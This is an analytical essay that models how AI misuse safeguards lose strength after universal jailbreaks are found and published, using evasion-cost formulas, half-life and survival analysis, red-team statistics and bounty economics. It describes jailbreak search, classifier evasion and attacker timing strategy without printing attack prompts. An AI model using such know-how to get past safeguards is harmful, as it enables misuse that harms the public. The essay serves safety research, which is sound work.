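# Modeling how AI misuse safeguards weaken after working attacks are published

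## Why a misuse safety argument can stop being true after release

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop an AI model from giving its users dangerous help. A model that can explain how viruses replicate or why a piece of software breaks is useful to vaccine researchers and network engineers, but also to people who mean harm, so its developer tries to turn those people away while still serving the others. Most developers do this in layers. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read each request and answer and block what looks dangerous. They also ban accounts that repeatedly make such requests, and they may check customers' identities so that banned users can't return under new names.

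A jailbreak, or attack, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get an answer to one question but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most dangerous requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, the government body that tests leading models), Davies likens it to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate, harmful information out of a model. The repetition matters because causing large-scale harm usually takes a long project with many questions, so an answer to just one of them is little help.

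Researchers define "universal" differently. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts a method as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a stricter definition. The answers must match what the model would give without safeguards, and turning a question into a working prompt must be automatic or trivial for a person to do. This second condition makes ease of copying part of the definition, so a method that requires an expert to improvise for every question doesn't qualify, however many questions the expert gets answered.

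Developers look for such holes by red-teaming, which means paying people to attack the safeguards and report what worked. The results can feed a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Clymer and colleagues wrote a complete one for an imaginary developer. Its top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected large-scale harm above some threshold. To support this claim, red-teamers try to get answers to dangerous requests chosen by experts, and the developer records how long they need. This gives the evasion cost, the time or money an attacker must spend to get past the safeguards. The safety case considers attacks by novices, people with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. If the evasion cost is high enough, most novices give up or run out of time, and expected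 harm stays under the threshold.

### A test result has a date

The argument depends heavily on the evasion cost, which a red team measures at one moment. Clymer and colleagues account for this in their example. Two of its supporting claims are that the evaluations give a cautious bound on the risk one month ahead, and that the safeguards will stay in place and remain as effective for as long as the deployment lasts. A test before release cannot by itself establish either claim, because both are about the future.

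A red team has a fixed number of people and hours, but after release, anyone with an account can look for weaknesses in the safeguards. Gray Swan (2026), a company that runs public attack competitions, reports a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers. They do not all work on one model, but the company's own count gives some idea of how much searching happens outside AI developers. Outsiders also talk to one another and can keep trying for longer, and persistence seems to help. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

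AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* states that during deployment "new methods of evading safeguards will emerge" and that more actors will try to use them. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* accordingly advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, because safeguards that were strong enough at release may become inadequate as new jailbreaks develop. It also advises them to plan for "maintenance safeguards", which are meant to keep the other safeguards working over time.

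More hours of searching make it more likely that someone will find a jailbreak, even if the safeguards stay exactly as strong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that skilled search turns up a universal jailbreak once in every 10,000 hours on average, and that each hour is as likely to succeed as any other. A red team that works for 1,000 hours has a chance of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, of finding one, so it will most likely report a clean result. If 5,000 outsiders spend 20 hours each, they can expect to find about ten in their 100,000 hours, and the chance that they find none is e^(−10), or roughly 1 in 22,000. Real outsiders are mostly less skilled than a hired team, and many of them will try the same ideas, so their hours should count for less. But even if each hour counted for a tenth as much, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak.

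### Finding an attack and copying one

Most people who search for jailbreaks have no harmful project of their own. But Clymer and colleagues point out that the risk can still rise if someone finds a universal jailbreak and shares it, and a novice with bad intentions uses it. Finding a way past good safeguards takes skill and time, most of it spent on failed attempts, while using a shared jailbreak may only require searching for it and pasting it in.

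AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives two timings that bear on how much effort a published attack saves. Its expert red-teamers tested two systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a flaw that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours of expert work and a new universal jailbreak, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop anything similar. AISI presents the difference as a sign that safeguards have improved, and it is. But the roughly fortyfold difference does not cleanly measure how much time publication saves an attacker, because the systems differed in strength as well as in whether a known attack worked on them. A clean measure would time the same people on the same model before and after an attack is published. The ten-minute figure is still informative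 because it includes the time spent finding the public flaw.

The effect on a safety case is easy to write down. A would-be attacker can find a way past the safeguards or obtain someone else's, and will presumably take the cheaper course:

evasion cost = min(cost of finding, cost of obtaining + cost of applying)

Before anyone publishes, a novice has nothing to obtain and faces the full cost of finding, which may be weeks of work or simply out of reach. On the day a working prompt appears online, the alternative drops to minutes. Nothing in the model has changed. Its weights, its classifiers and the rules for banning accounts are what they were during the test. The red team's figure for the cost of finding may still be perfectly correct; it has just stopped being the figure that decides what a novice can do. (Bans can keep the cost of applying above zero, if the safeguards still notice some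 of the attempts.)

A published jailbreak can help a casual user get past safeguards, but it doesn't supply skill at biology or at breaking into networks, so that user may still be unable to do harm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates the two in a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. On that scale, "capability gain" measures how far the model's output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and "ease of weaponization" measures how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to use a known recipe. AISI cautions that a model's compliance does not show that its answer was accurate or that a novice could have used it.

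### Three degrees of publicity

How far the evasion cost falls, and for whom, depends on where an attack goes once someone has found it.

A working attack may stay private. If the finder reports it to the developer in confidence, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the company can usually fix it. But they describe this route as unreliable, since only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks, and their bounty programs for chemical, biological and nuclear risks require researchers to keep silent, possibly even with other developers whose models have the same vulnerability. When Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (then xAI) in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. If the finder instead keeps the attack private and intends to use it, only one person or group gains, but the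 developer has no report to act on.

An attack can also circulate among specialists, in a closed group or on a black market. Outsiders must know someone or pay for it, while insiders get it almost for free. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical red team the means to buy jailbreaks on the dark web, as a novice might. These groups can also include non-experts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. If so, members who lack the skills can learn from a teacher without anyone publishing the attack.

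Someone may also post the attack openly, ready to use, so that everyone can get it with almost no effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on X because the alternative is to keep their findings private indefinitely. They consider it unsafe to post an attack openly before it is fixed, because bad actors can extract dangerous information from the model in the meantime.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), offers a finer scale. Its "diffusion" axis runs from a single sophisticated team, to semi-capable groups that share methods, to an openly published technique, and finally to an openly published prompt. The distinction between the last two stages matters because readers of a paper that describes a technique without a working prompt still have to build the attack. Such a paper does little for novices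 until someone packages the technique, so its immediate effect is similar to that of sharing among specialists.

Schemes for rating jailbreaks have begun to account for publicity. On Anthropic's draft scale, a public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a shared framework in November 2026. Half of its rating is likelihood, which combines ease of deployment with ease of discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes ease of discovery as how easily others can find and reproduce the technique. Both schemes are provisional, and both describe an attack on the day someone rates it. A single post can move an attack from zero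 to the full score overnight, so a safety case that has to hold for a year needs an estimate of how often that happens.

### Gains and repairs

Publishing an attack also helps the developer, who can read the same post as the novice. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' example collects jailbreaks from the internet and a bounty program, adds them to the training data of its model and classifiers, and updates these every 24 hours. The most widely shared attack is therefore probably also fixed fastest, while an attack that malicious users keep private reaches almost nobody but may work for months. Which does more damage depends on how many people have the attack and for how long, and no general principle settles that. The difficult case may well be an attack shared within a circle of specialists, if the circle is large enough to include someone dangerous and quiet enough that the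 developer never hears of the attack.

The protection that a safeguard gives against novices drops when an attack becomes public and recovers when defenders fix it. Over a year, the level of protection depends on how quickly new attacks appear and spread compared with how quickly defenders fix them. Both speeds can change. Davies stresses that attackers and defenders evolve together, with attacks growing more sophisticated as defenses improve. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, don't recover in this way. AISI notes that the developer no longer hosts such a model and cannot patch it, and that users can disable its monitoring. A model of decay and repair therefore applies only to systems that the developer hosts and can change.

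A model of how safeguards weaken must first define "weaker". A safeguard's half-life could mean the time until it has lost half of a stated measure of strength, or the time until there is a 50% chance that it has been broken, and the two can differ widely. The chain of causes starts with the publication rate (λ), the number of new universal jailbreaks that become public per year. Each published attack then spreads, and its reach (F) is the share of would-be attackers who have obtained it by a given day. They can use it only during its exposure time (τ), the days from publication until it stops working. Publication rate and exposure time together determine availability (A), the share of days on which at least one public universal jailbreak works. Frequent attacks and slow fixes push availability towards 100%.

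After availability and reach, the next quantity in the model is uplift, the harm expected with the AI model deployed minus the harm expected without it. Under the safety case, uplift was supposed to stay below a threshold. The harm expected without the AI model also changes over time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the capability gain would have been real. Today every scanner detects it, so the gain is zero.

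A developer can plan its response to rising risk around a trigger and a grace period. A trigger is an observation, fixed in advance, that obliges the developer to reassess the safety case. The grace period is the time the developer allows itself between noticing a rise in risk and correcting it. A government may intervene before the trigger is met or the grace period ends. In June 2026, a US order over a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 within days of release.

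## What a safeguard's half-life measures

In physics, a half-life is the time in which half the atoms of a radioactive sample decay. An old atom is no more likely to decay than a new one, so the half-life stays constant. For an AI safeguard, the term can refer to at least four quantities, which can differ widely for the same system: the time until someone first breaks the safeguard, the time in which the effort needed to evade it halves, the time for which a published attack keeps working, and the time until a detector that nobody updates misses twice as many attacks.

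### Four quantities with one name

The median time to a first break is closest to the physical meaning of half-life. If 100 comparable safeguards go into service on the same day and attackers have broken 50 of them by day 200, the half-life is 200 days. This figure depends on the attackers as well as the safeguard, because the same classifier lasts longer when fewer people attack it. It also depends on what counts as a break. Shortly after the release of Claude Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have got around the model's safety layer. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, in which case the safeguards had been broken by one definition but not by the other. For a safety case about novices, the relevant break is the first universal jailbreak that becomes public.

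A safeguard's half-life is the time it takes for the effort needed to evade it to halve for a particular kind of attacker. If a novice needs 40 hours in January and 20 in July, the half-life is six months. Clymer and colleagues measure this effort as a curve relating the hours an attacker spends to the number of dangerous requests the model fulfills. Anyone quoting a half-life must therefore specify the number of requests, since the first answer might become easy to get while the twentieth stays hard. The effort can also rise, as it did between the two systems that AISI tested for biological misuse, though comparing one system with a later one can't show whether either weakened after release.

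The half-life of published attacks is the median of the exposure time τ, which is how long an attack keeps working after publication. It depends on the attack and on how quickly the developer repairs the safeguard. If someone publishes eleven attacks and the sixth to fail does so after 12 days, the half-life is 12 days. A developer wants this number to be small and the time to a first break to be large, so "a half-life of 12 days" could be good news or very bad news, depending on which of the two it refers to.

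A frozen detector's decline is measured by the doubling time of its miss rate rather than by a half-life. Because the detector itself stays the same, the doubling time reflects how well it matches the attacks now in circulation. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found in one experiment that such a detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. That is 4.8 doublings, or one every 1.9 months if the growth was steady, which two endpoints can't establish. Over the same period, the share of attacks caught fell only from 99.8% to 94.5%. If the miss rate kept doubling at that pace, the share caught would take about 15 months from the start to fall by half. The figure therefore depends on whether one counts the attacks missed or the attacks caught.

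### The mathematics of a first break

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, describes a first break with two functions. The survival function S(t) is the probability that nobody has broken the safeguard by time t. The hazard is the rate at which breaks occur at a given moment among safeguards that are still intact. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) sets out the relation between them:

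S(t) = exp(−hazard accumulated from 0 to t)

If universal jailbreaks become public independently of one another and at a steady rate, the hazard is simply the publication rate λ. The accumulated hazard is then λt, so

S(t) = exp(−λt), and half-life = ln 2/λ ≈ 0.693/λ

With an invented λ of one per year, the half-life is 253 days. The average time to a first break is a full year, but only 37% of safeguards last that long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies this model to how AI agents fail at long tasks, and points out that under a constant hazard, the half-life is also the median remaining life from any starting point. A safeguard that has survived for two years therefore has a median of 253 days left, the same as one that has just been released.

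That is hard to believe if more people attack a model each year. Suppose instead that search effort grows at rate g and that the hazard grows in proportion, so that it equals λe^(gt). Adding it up from release to time t gives

S(t) = exp(−(λ/g)(e^(gt) − 1))

and setting S(t) to one half gives

half-life = (1/g) ln(1 + g ln 2/λ)

The same formula, with λe^(ga) in place of λ, gives the remaining half-life of a safeguard still intact at age a. The table uses the same invented starting rate of one per year and assumes that search effort doubles every year, so g is ln 2, or about 0.693.

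| Age of the intact safeguard | Hazard per year, growing search | Remaining half-life, constant search | Remaining half-life, growing search |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 253 days | 207 days |
| 1 year | 2 | 253 days | 113 days |
| 2 years | 4 | 253 days | 60 days |

At release, the half-lives under the two assumptions differ by about six weeks. After two quiet years, anyone still using the constant-hazard figure would overstate the remaining half-life fourfold.

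The hazard could also fall, because searchers run out of easy holes or because the developer keeps strengthening the system. In the formula, g is then negative. If the hazard starts at one per year and halves every five months, it adds up to only 0.6 over all time, and 55% of safeguards never break. Because fewer than half ever break, there is no half-life for a first break.

### What happens when the data mix systems

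Nobody can observe a hazard directly on one safeguard, which has only one first break. Researchers have to pool many cases, and pooling can create a trend that no single case follows. Imagine that half of all safeguards are weak, with a constant hazard of four per year, and half are strong, with a constant hazard of 0.5. The pooled hazard starts at 2.25. After a year nearly all the weak safeguards have broken, and the hazard among the survivors is 0.6. None of them has become any stronger. (Survival is still good news about a particular system, since it makes it more likely that the system was one of the strong ones.)

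Researchers studying AI agents have already run into this problem. Ord warned in a 2025 footnote that averaging over tasks of different difficulty would make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Ord nevertheless gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton found a falling hazard for every model. Zhao (2026) then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve behind that reanalysis can't show whether the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising hazards can produce the same falling curve. Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly and measuring how often the runs agree.

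The closest thing to such data on jailbreaks is in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026). Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to each of three small models, repeating each prompt word for word until it worked or had failed ten times. The hazard was largely constant for two of the models but fell for the third, Phi-3 Mini, where 43% of the prompts had worked by the fifth try and only another 9% by the tenth. It may have fallen because a few easy prompts succeeded early, leaving the hard ones. The experiment measured time in tries and provides no way to convert tries into days of deployment.

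### Steps that average into a curve

In a single system, evasion cost moves in steps rather than decaying smoothly. It drops on the day someone publishes a working prompt and rises again when the developer fixes the hole. The recovery can be partial, because readers of the post have learned what kind of attack works and may need only a small change to revive it. But a fix that blocks a whole family of attacks can leave the system stronger than before. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the flagship models of leading companies, and the most robust safeguards in it appear to result from more than a year of repeated improvement to layered defenses.

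A half-life calculated from two tests of such a system depends almost entirely on their dates. Suppose a system's safeguards take 40 hours to evade at release, when the first test is run. On day 180 someone publishes an attack that cuts the time to half an hour. On day 190 the developer fixes it, and the time returns to 30 hours. A second test on day 179 would show no decay. If it were run on day 180, after the attack was published, it would show an 80-fold drop, or 6.3 halvings, for a half-life of 28 days. On day 200 it would show a drop of a quarter, for a half-life of 482 days.

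Averaging over many systems produces smooth curves. Suppose that 1,000 systems each take 40 hours to evade at first, that each faces a constant hazard of one public attack per year, that an attack cuts the evasion time to half an hour, and that nobody fixes anything. The average evasion time after t years is 0.5 + 39.5e^(−t) hours, which falls smoothly to about 20 hours after 253 days. At that point, about 500 systems still take 40 hours to evade and the rest take half an hour. If novices give up after ten hours, a reader who sees only the average would conclude that every system is holding, when about half are open to anyone who can search the web.

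The average is useful to someone who watches hundreds of systems, such as an insurer or a regulator. A developer with one model needs to know how likely the effort an attack takes is to drop suddenly, and by how much. For their worst case, Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards in a single day, instead of using a decay curve.

### Whether the term is worth using

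The best reason to speak of a half-life is that it gives evidence an expiry date. Without one, people may rely on a red-team report for as long as the model is on sale. A hazard rate shows how quickly the report becomes outdated, but the half-life is usually too late an expiry date. Under a constant hazard of one break per year, the chance of a break reaches 10% after 38 days, so a developer that tolerates no more than that would need fresh evidence more than seven months before the half-life. If search effort doubles every year, the chance reaches 10% after 37 days. Assuming a constant hazard therefore causes almost no error over a few weeks, provided that the starting rate is right, but a large error over two years.

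A half-life might also help people compare systems. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in a test built from more than 60 common jailbreaks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were open to many universal ones. Its organizers plan to update the ranking with each major release, but the ranking doesn't estimate how long a clean result lasts, as a half-life would. A half-life measured in days would make unpopular models look safer than they are, because few people attack them. Measuring it in hours of attacker effort would be fairer.

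Even with a fair unit, the median has to include the cases in which the safeguard held. Topol reports a median of two tries to a jailbreak for Llama 3.2, although 90% of the prompts had failed after all ten tries, so the median must cover only the prompts that worked. Phi-3 Mini has the same median, although 52% of the prompts succeeded against it. Treating these medians as half-lives would rank the two models as equals. Llama's true half-life on this test is longer than ten tries, but the experiment stopped too soon to measure it.

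A more basic objection is that atoms don't choose when to decay, while attackers do choose when to attack. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* works out what a calculating attacker would do with a secret jailbreak. Waiting is risky, because the chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months. But waiting also pays, because models become more useful to misuse, and the essay assumes that each doubling of capability, every d months, adds one unit to the value of an attack. The expected value of waiting for w months is then

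2^(−w/h) × (1 + w/d)

which is greatest at w = h/ln 2 − d, or at zero if that is negative. With the essay's d of 4.3 months, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should hold it for 13 months. If the half-life is under about three months, the attacker should use it at once.

Attackers who reason like this would wait, then attack in a burst when a sufficiently capable model comes out. A hazard estimated during the quiet period would be far too low. The essay offers no direct evidence that anyone is hoarding jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely, and people who post attacks for recognition have little reason to wait. The essay also treats h as constant, which assumes that attacks have the same regularity its conclusion casts doubt on for safeguards. Still, there must be some reason to expect a constant hazard, and the most obvious one no longer applies if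 attackers can choose when to act.

Nobody appears to have published a measured half-life for an AI safeguard in any of the four senses. The essay leaves h as a free parameter, and Clymer and colleagues give no figure. Topol's curves come from small models running on a laptop, and the doubling time of 1.9 months is only a calculation from two numbers that Piet and colleagues report. For now, anyone who wants a half-life for a first break has to calculate it from an estimate of λ.

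## How often new working attacks appear

The publication rate λ, the number of new universal jailbreaks that become public in a year, is the product of three factors:

λ = skilled search hours per year × finds per hour × share of finds made public

If two people discover the same jailbreak, it counts as one find. The number of finds per hour depends mostly on how strong the safeguards are, the number of hours depends on how many people want to break the model, and the last factor depends on what finders do with their discoveries. Researchers have measured only the finds per hour in any detail, and those measurements are easy to misread.

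### Finds per hour

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get a classifier-guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Extending an attack to new questions was slow, and even after answering seven, all four needed at least three hours for the eighth.

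The 50 hours cover only the people who succeeded, so we can't conclude that skilled people find one universal jailbreak per 50 hours. To calculate the rate, we would have to divide the number of jailbreaks found by everyone's hours, including those of the 335 people who passed the first question but never finished.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four generations of Anthropic's classifiers. Paid outside testers tried to break each generation using eight target questions. An answer passed if its score for harmful detail was at least half that of the unguarded model's answer.

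| System | Attempts | Attacks that answered six or more | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first screen, stronger second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system, which also reads the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

On the oldest system, the testers behind the four complete jailbreaks reported an average of 27 hours of work. On the newest system, all testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts, or about 114 attempts an hour. If testers of the oldest system worked at that pace, their attempts took roughly 6,100 hours, or 1,500 hours per complete jailbreak, which is more than fifty times the average the successful testers reported.

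The table is also weaker evidence of progress than it seems. If the newest system were as easy to break as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 complete jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. The count of attacks that answered six or more questions is a little more informative. Under the same assumption, there would be 3.7 such attacks on average, and one or fewer about 12% of the time. Even this comparison is rough, because Anthropic also replaced four of the questions and raised the top reward during this period.

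### Expert timings and automated searches

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and it measures how long its own specialists need to find one. Its two timings for biological misuse are ten minutes and seven hours. Only the seven-hour timing belongs in the publication rate, because the expert in the ten-minute test reused a public attack. A single timing leaves the rate very uncertain. If specialists find attacks at a constant rate, one find after seven hours gives a 90% confidence interval from one every 2.3 hours to one every 136 hours.

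In April 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. The security vendor Penligent, relaying OpenAI's system card, writes that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

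These timings don't carry over from one domain or developer to another. Davies says his team took about five hours to break one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about half an hour to five hours. Any estimate of the publication rate therefore has to specify the model and the domain.

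FAR.AI researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote a toolkit that recombines them automatically (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and calculated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $24 in the cyber domain and $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the researchers estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for either model this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

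The $14,000 figure is a lower bound on cost, and it covers only one method of search. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and it reports that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. If outsiders spent a hypothetical $10,000 a year running the toolkit, they could expect to find fewer than one working attack a year against the two strongest models and about 400 against Grok's cyber safeguards, though many of the 400 would presumably be near-copies. The publication rate hardly matters for a model that weak, because some public attack will almost always work.

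Some newer results use another unit, the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026 and includes a test in which automated attackers adapt to the model's replies. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n, so the results form a survival curve. OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But a prompt that gets one bad answer may be far from universal, so this does not mean a universal jailbreak now takes five times as long to find.

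### What a clean test allows

The most useful result for a safety case is a long test that finds nothing, because it puts a ceiling on the rate. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT). The ceiling is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = ln 20/T ≈ 3.0/T

If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. This is what "95% confidence" means here.

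In 1,736 hours of red-teaming, testers found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the newest system in Cunningham and colleagues' study. Rounding down to 1,700 hours for a worked example gives a ceiling of 3.0/1,700 = 0.00176 finds per hour, or one per 567 hours. Suppose also that outsiders spend 10,000 skilled hours a year on the model and publish everything they find. Every input to the example except the red-teaming total is invented, including those introduced later.

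λ ≤ 10,000 × 0.00176 × 1 = 17.6 per year

The rate is one new public universal jailbreak every 21 days. A 1,700-hour test that offered substantial rewards and produced no complete success can't rule out that rate.

The ceiling is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. At 4.1 new attacks a year, or one every 90 days, the test would have been clean half the time, and a rate of zero also fits the result. A developer that plans with the ceiling is choosing to be cautious until deployment data can narrow the range.

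When outsiders publish every attack they find, the ceiling on λ is three times the ratio of yearly search hours to test hours. To show that attacks appear at most once a year, a developer would therefore need a clean test three times as long as outsiders' total skilled search time that year. In the example, that is 30,000 hours, nearly 18 times the testing that Anthropic's program provided.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer clean test. It estimates that 183 active testers spent 4,720 hours on an early prototype without getting sufficiently detailed answers to all ten target questions. With the same invented search hours, the ceiling would be 6.4 a year. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have sold it. The hours are also uncertain, because the researchers inferred them from usage logs and calibrated them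 on testers' reports. The ends of their 90% interval, 3,242 and 7,417 hours, give ceilings of 9.3 and 4.0 a year respectively.

The ceiling also depends on the definition of "universal". One attack on the newest system got answers to six or seven of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that works on a majority of target questions, so by that definition their testers found one. Counting one universal jailbreak instead of none changes the 3.0 in the formula to 4.74 and raises the ceiling to 28 a year, or one every 13 days. Under FAR.AI's threshold of more than three quarters of requests, the attack would count only if it got seven answers.

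### Who took the test

The formula treats every hour of searching as equal, but a few people find most of the attacks. In the public challenge, four of the 339 people who passed the first question finished, or 1.2%. If people with that level of ability are equally rare elsewhere, a team of 100 testers has a 31% chance of including none of them. Such a team could search for 1,700 hours or 17,000 and still find nothing. If 100 testers all fail, the same statistical rule, applied to people instead of hours, implies that up to 3% of similar people might still succeed. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 skilled outsiders, that would be up to 30 people.

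Something like this happened with the two-stage system in the table. Its paid testers made 569,000 attempts without a complete jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A ceiling calculated from the paid testers' hours would have applied only to people like them. AISI's specialists may also be a different population. The slowest rate compatible with their finding an attack in seven hours is one per 136 hours, about four times the ceiling in the worked example, though they were attacking a different system.

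Other differences between testers and malicious users affect the rate in different directions. Anthropic gave its testers the questions in advance and told them which answers passed. A novice gets no such feedback and may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible one, so testers may find jailbreaks faster than an attacker working alone. But testers stop when they qualify for payment. Sharma and colleagues paid for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and they acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Many of the reports that scored best in their test also did so more because of weak grading than because of flaws in the safeguards. Some testers reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points through length.

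The measured rate also depends on which questions the test uses. In the same test, only four reports contained a working attack on the hardest question, while more than 30 did on the easiest. If the questions a real attacker needs answered resemble the easy ones, the test underestimates how often new working attacks appear.

The tested system may also differ from the one that customers use. Anthropic warns that it did not deploy the classifiers used in its public challenge. The deployed ones were smaller and meant to block fewer innocent requests, and either difference could make them weaker. The release candidate did block 98.3% of a set of earlier successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. This suggests that it handles old attacks well, but the publication rate depends on how often people find new ones.

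Sometimes an attack works because of a programming error rather than a weakness in the classifier. Sharma and colleagues received a report of what looked like a universal jailbreak, then discovered that a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) through after the classifier flagged an answer. Any software update could introduce another such error, which tests run before the update would not catch.

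### Rewards for silence

The worked example assumes that finders publish every attack. Many won't, partly because developers pay them not to. Anthropic's bounty program offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2025, and the later tests raised the maximum to $35,000. If outsiders published only one attack in five and reported the rest to the developer, the ceiling would fall from 17.6 published attacks a year to 3.5, or one every 104 days.

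How well a bounty competes with publicity depends on what it pays per hour of work. Anthropic calculates a rate of $520 an hour, based on $26,000 for about 50 hours of skilled work, but this counts only the hours of those who succeed. A tester who finds one complete jailbreak per 567 hours, the fastest average rate that the clean test allows, would earn at most $62 an hour from a $35,000 prize, apart from smaller payments for partial success. The rare expert who can reliably find one in 50 hours has a strong incentive to take part, but an average participant might gain more from a post that attracts attention.

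A bounty also brings in people who would not otherwise have searched. Suppose that it doubles the search hours. If it diverts 60% of all finds from publication, the number published falls by a fifth, but if it diverts only 40%, the number rises by a fifth. This leaves out the main benefit of reporting, which is that the developer can fix the hole before someone else finds and publishes it. (A find sold on a black market is not public either, but the buyer is probably more dangerous than the average reader of a post. Anthropic has vendors watch for such sales, partly to learn whether its bounty pays too little.)

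### The growth of search

No one knows how many skilled hours outsiders spend on a given model, but the tests give some sense of scale. Sharma and colleagues' 183 active testers averaged about 26 hours each, so the hypothetical 10,000 hours would take about 390 such people, less than 2% of Gray Swan's community of red-teamers. Anthropic expects limited interest in bypassing its classifiers, because they block only a narrow range of uses and customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. This seems right for chemical and biological weapons but is less convincing for hacking, where many security professionals have legitimate reasons to want what the safeguards block.

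If search hours double every year and nothing else changes, the ceiling in the example rises from 17.6 in the first year to 35 in the second and 71 in the third. Safeguards would have to become twice as hard to break each year to keep the publication rate constant. They might, since AISI's timings suggest that a developer who invests heavily can make its safeguards much more than twice as hard to break in six months. But attackers improve too, so the number of attacks found per hour depends on both sides' efforts.

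Automation could increase search hours faster than any growth in the number of people searching. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a tool lets one person do in an hour what used to take ten, 10,000 hours of human effort would achieve what used to take 100,000, and the ceiling in the example would rise to 176 attacks a year, or about one every two days. Attackers can then use money in place of skill, as they can with FAR.AI's toolkit.

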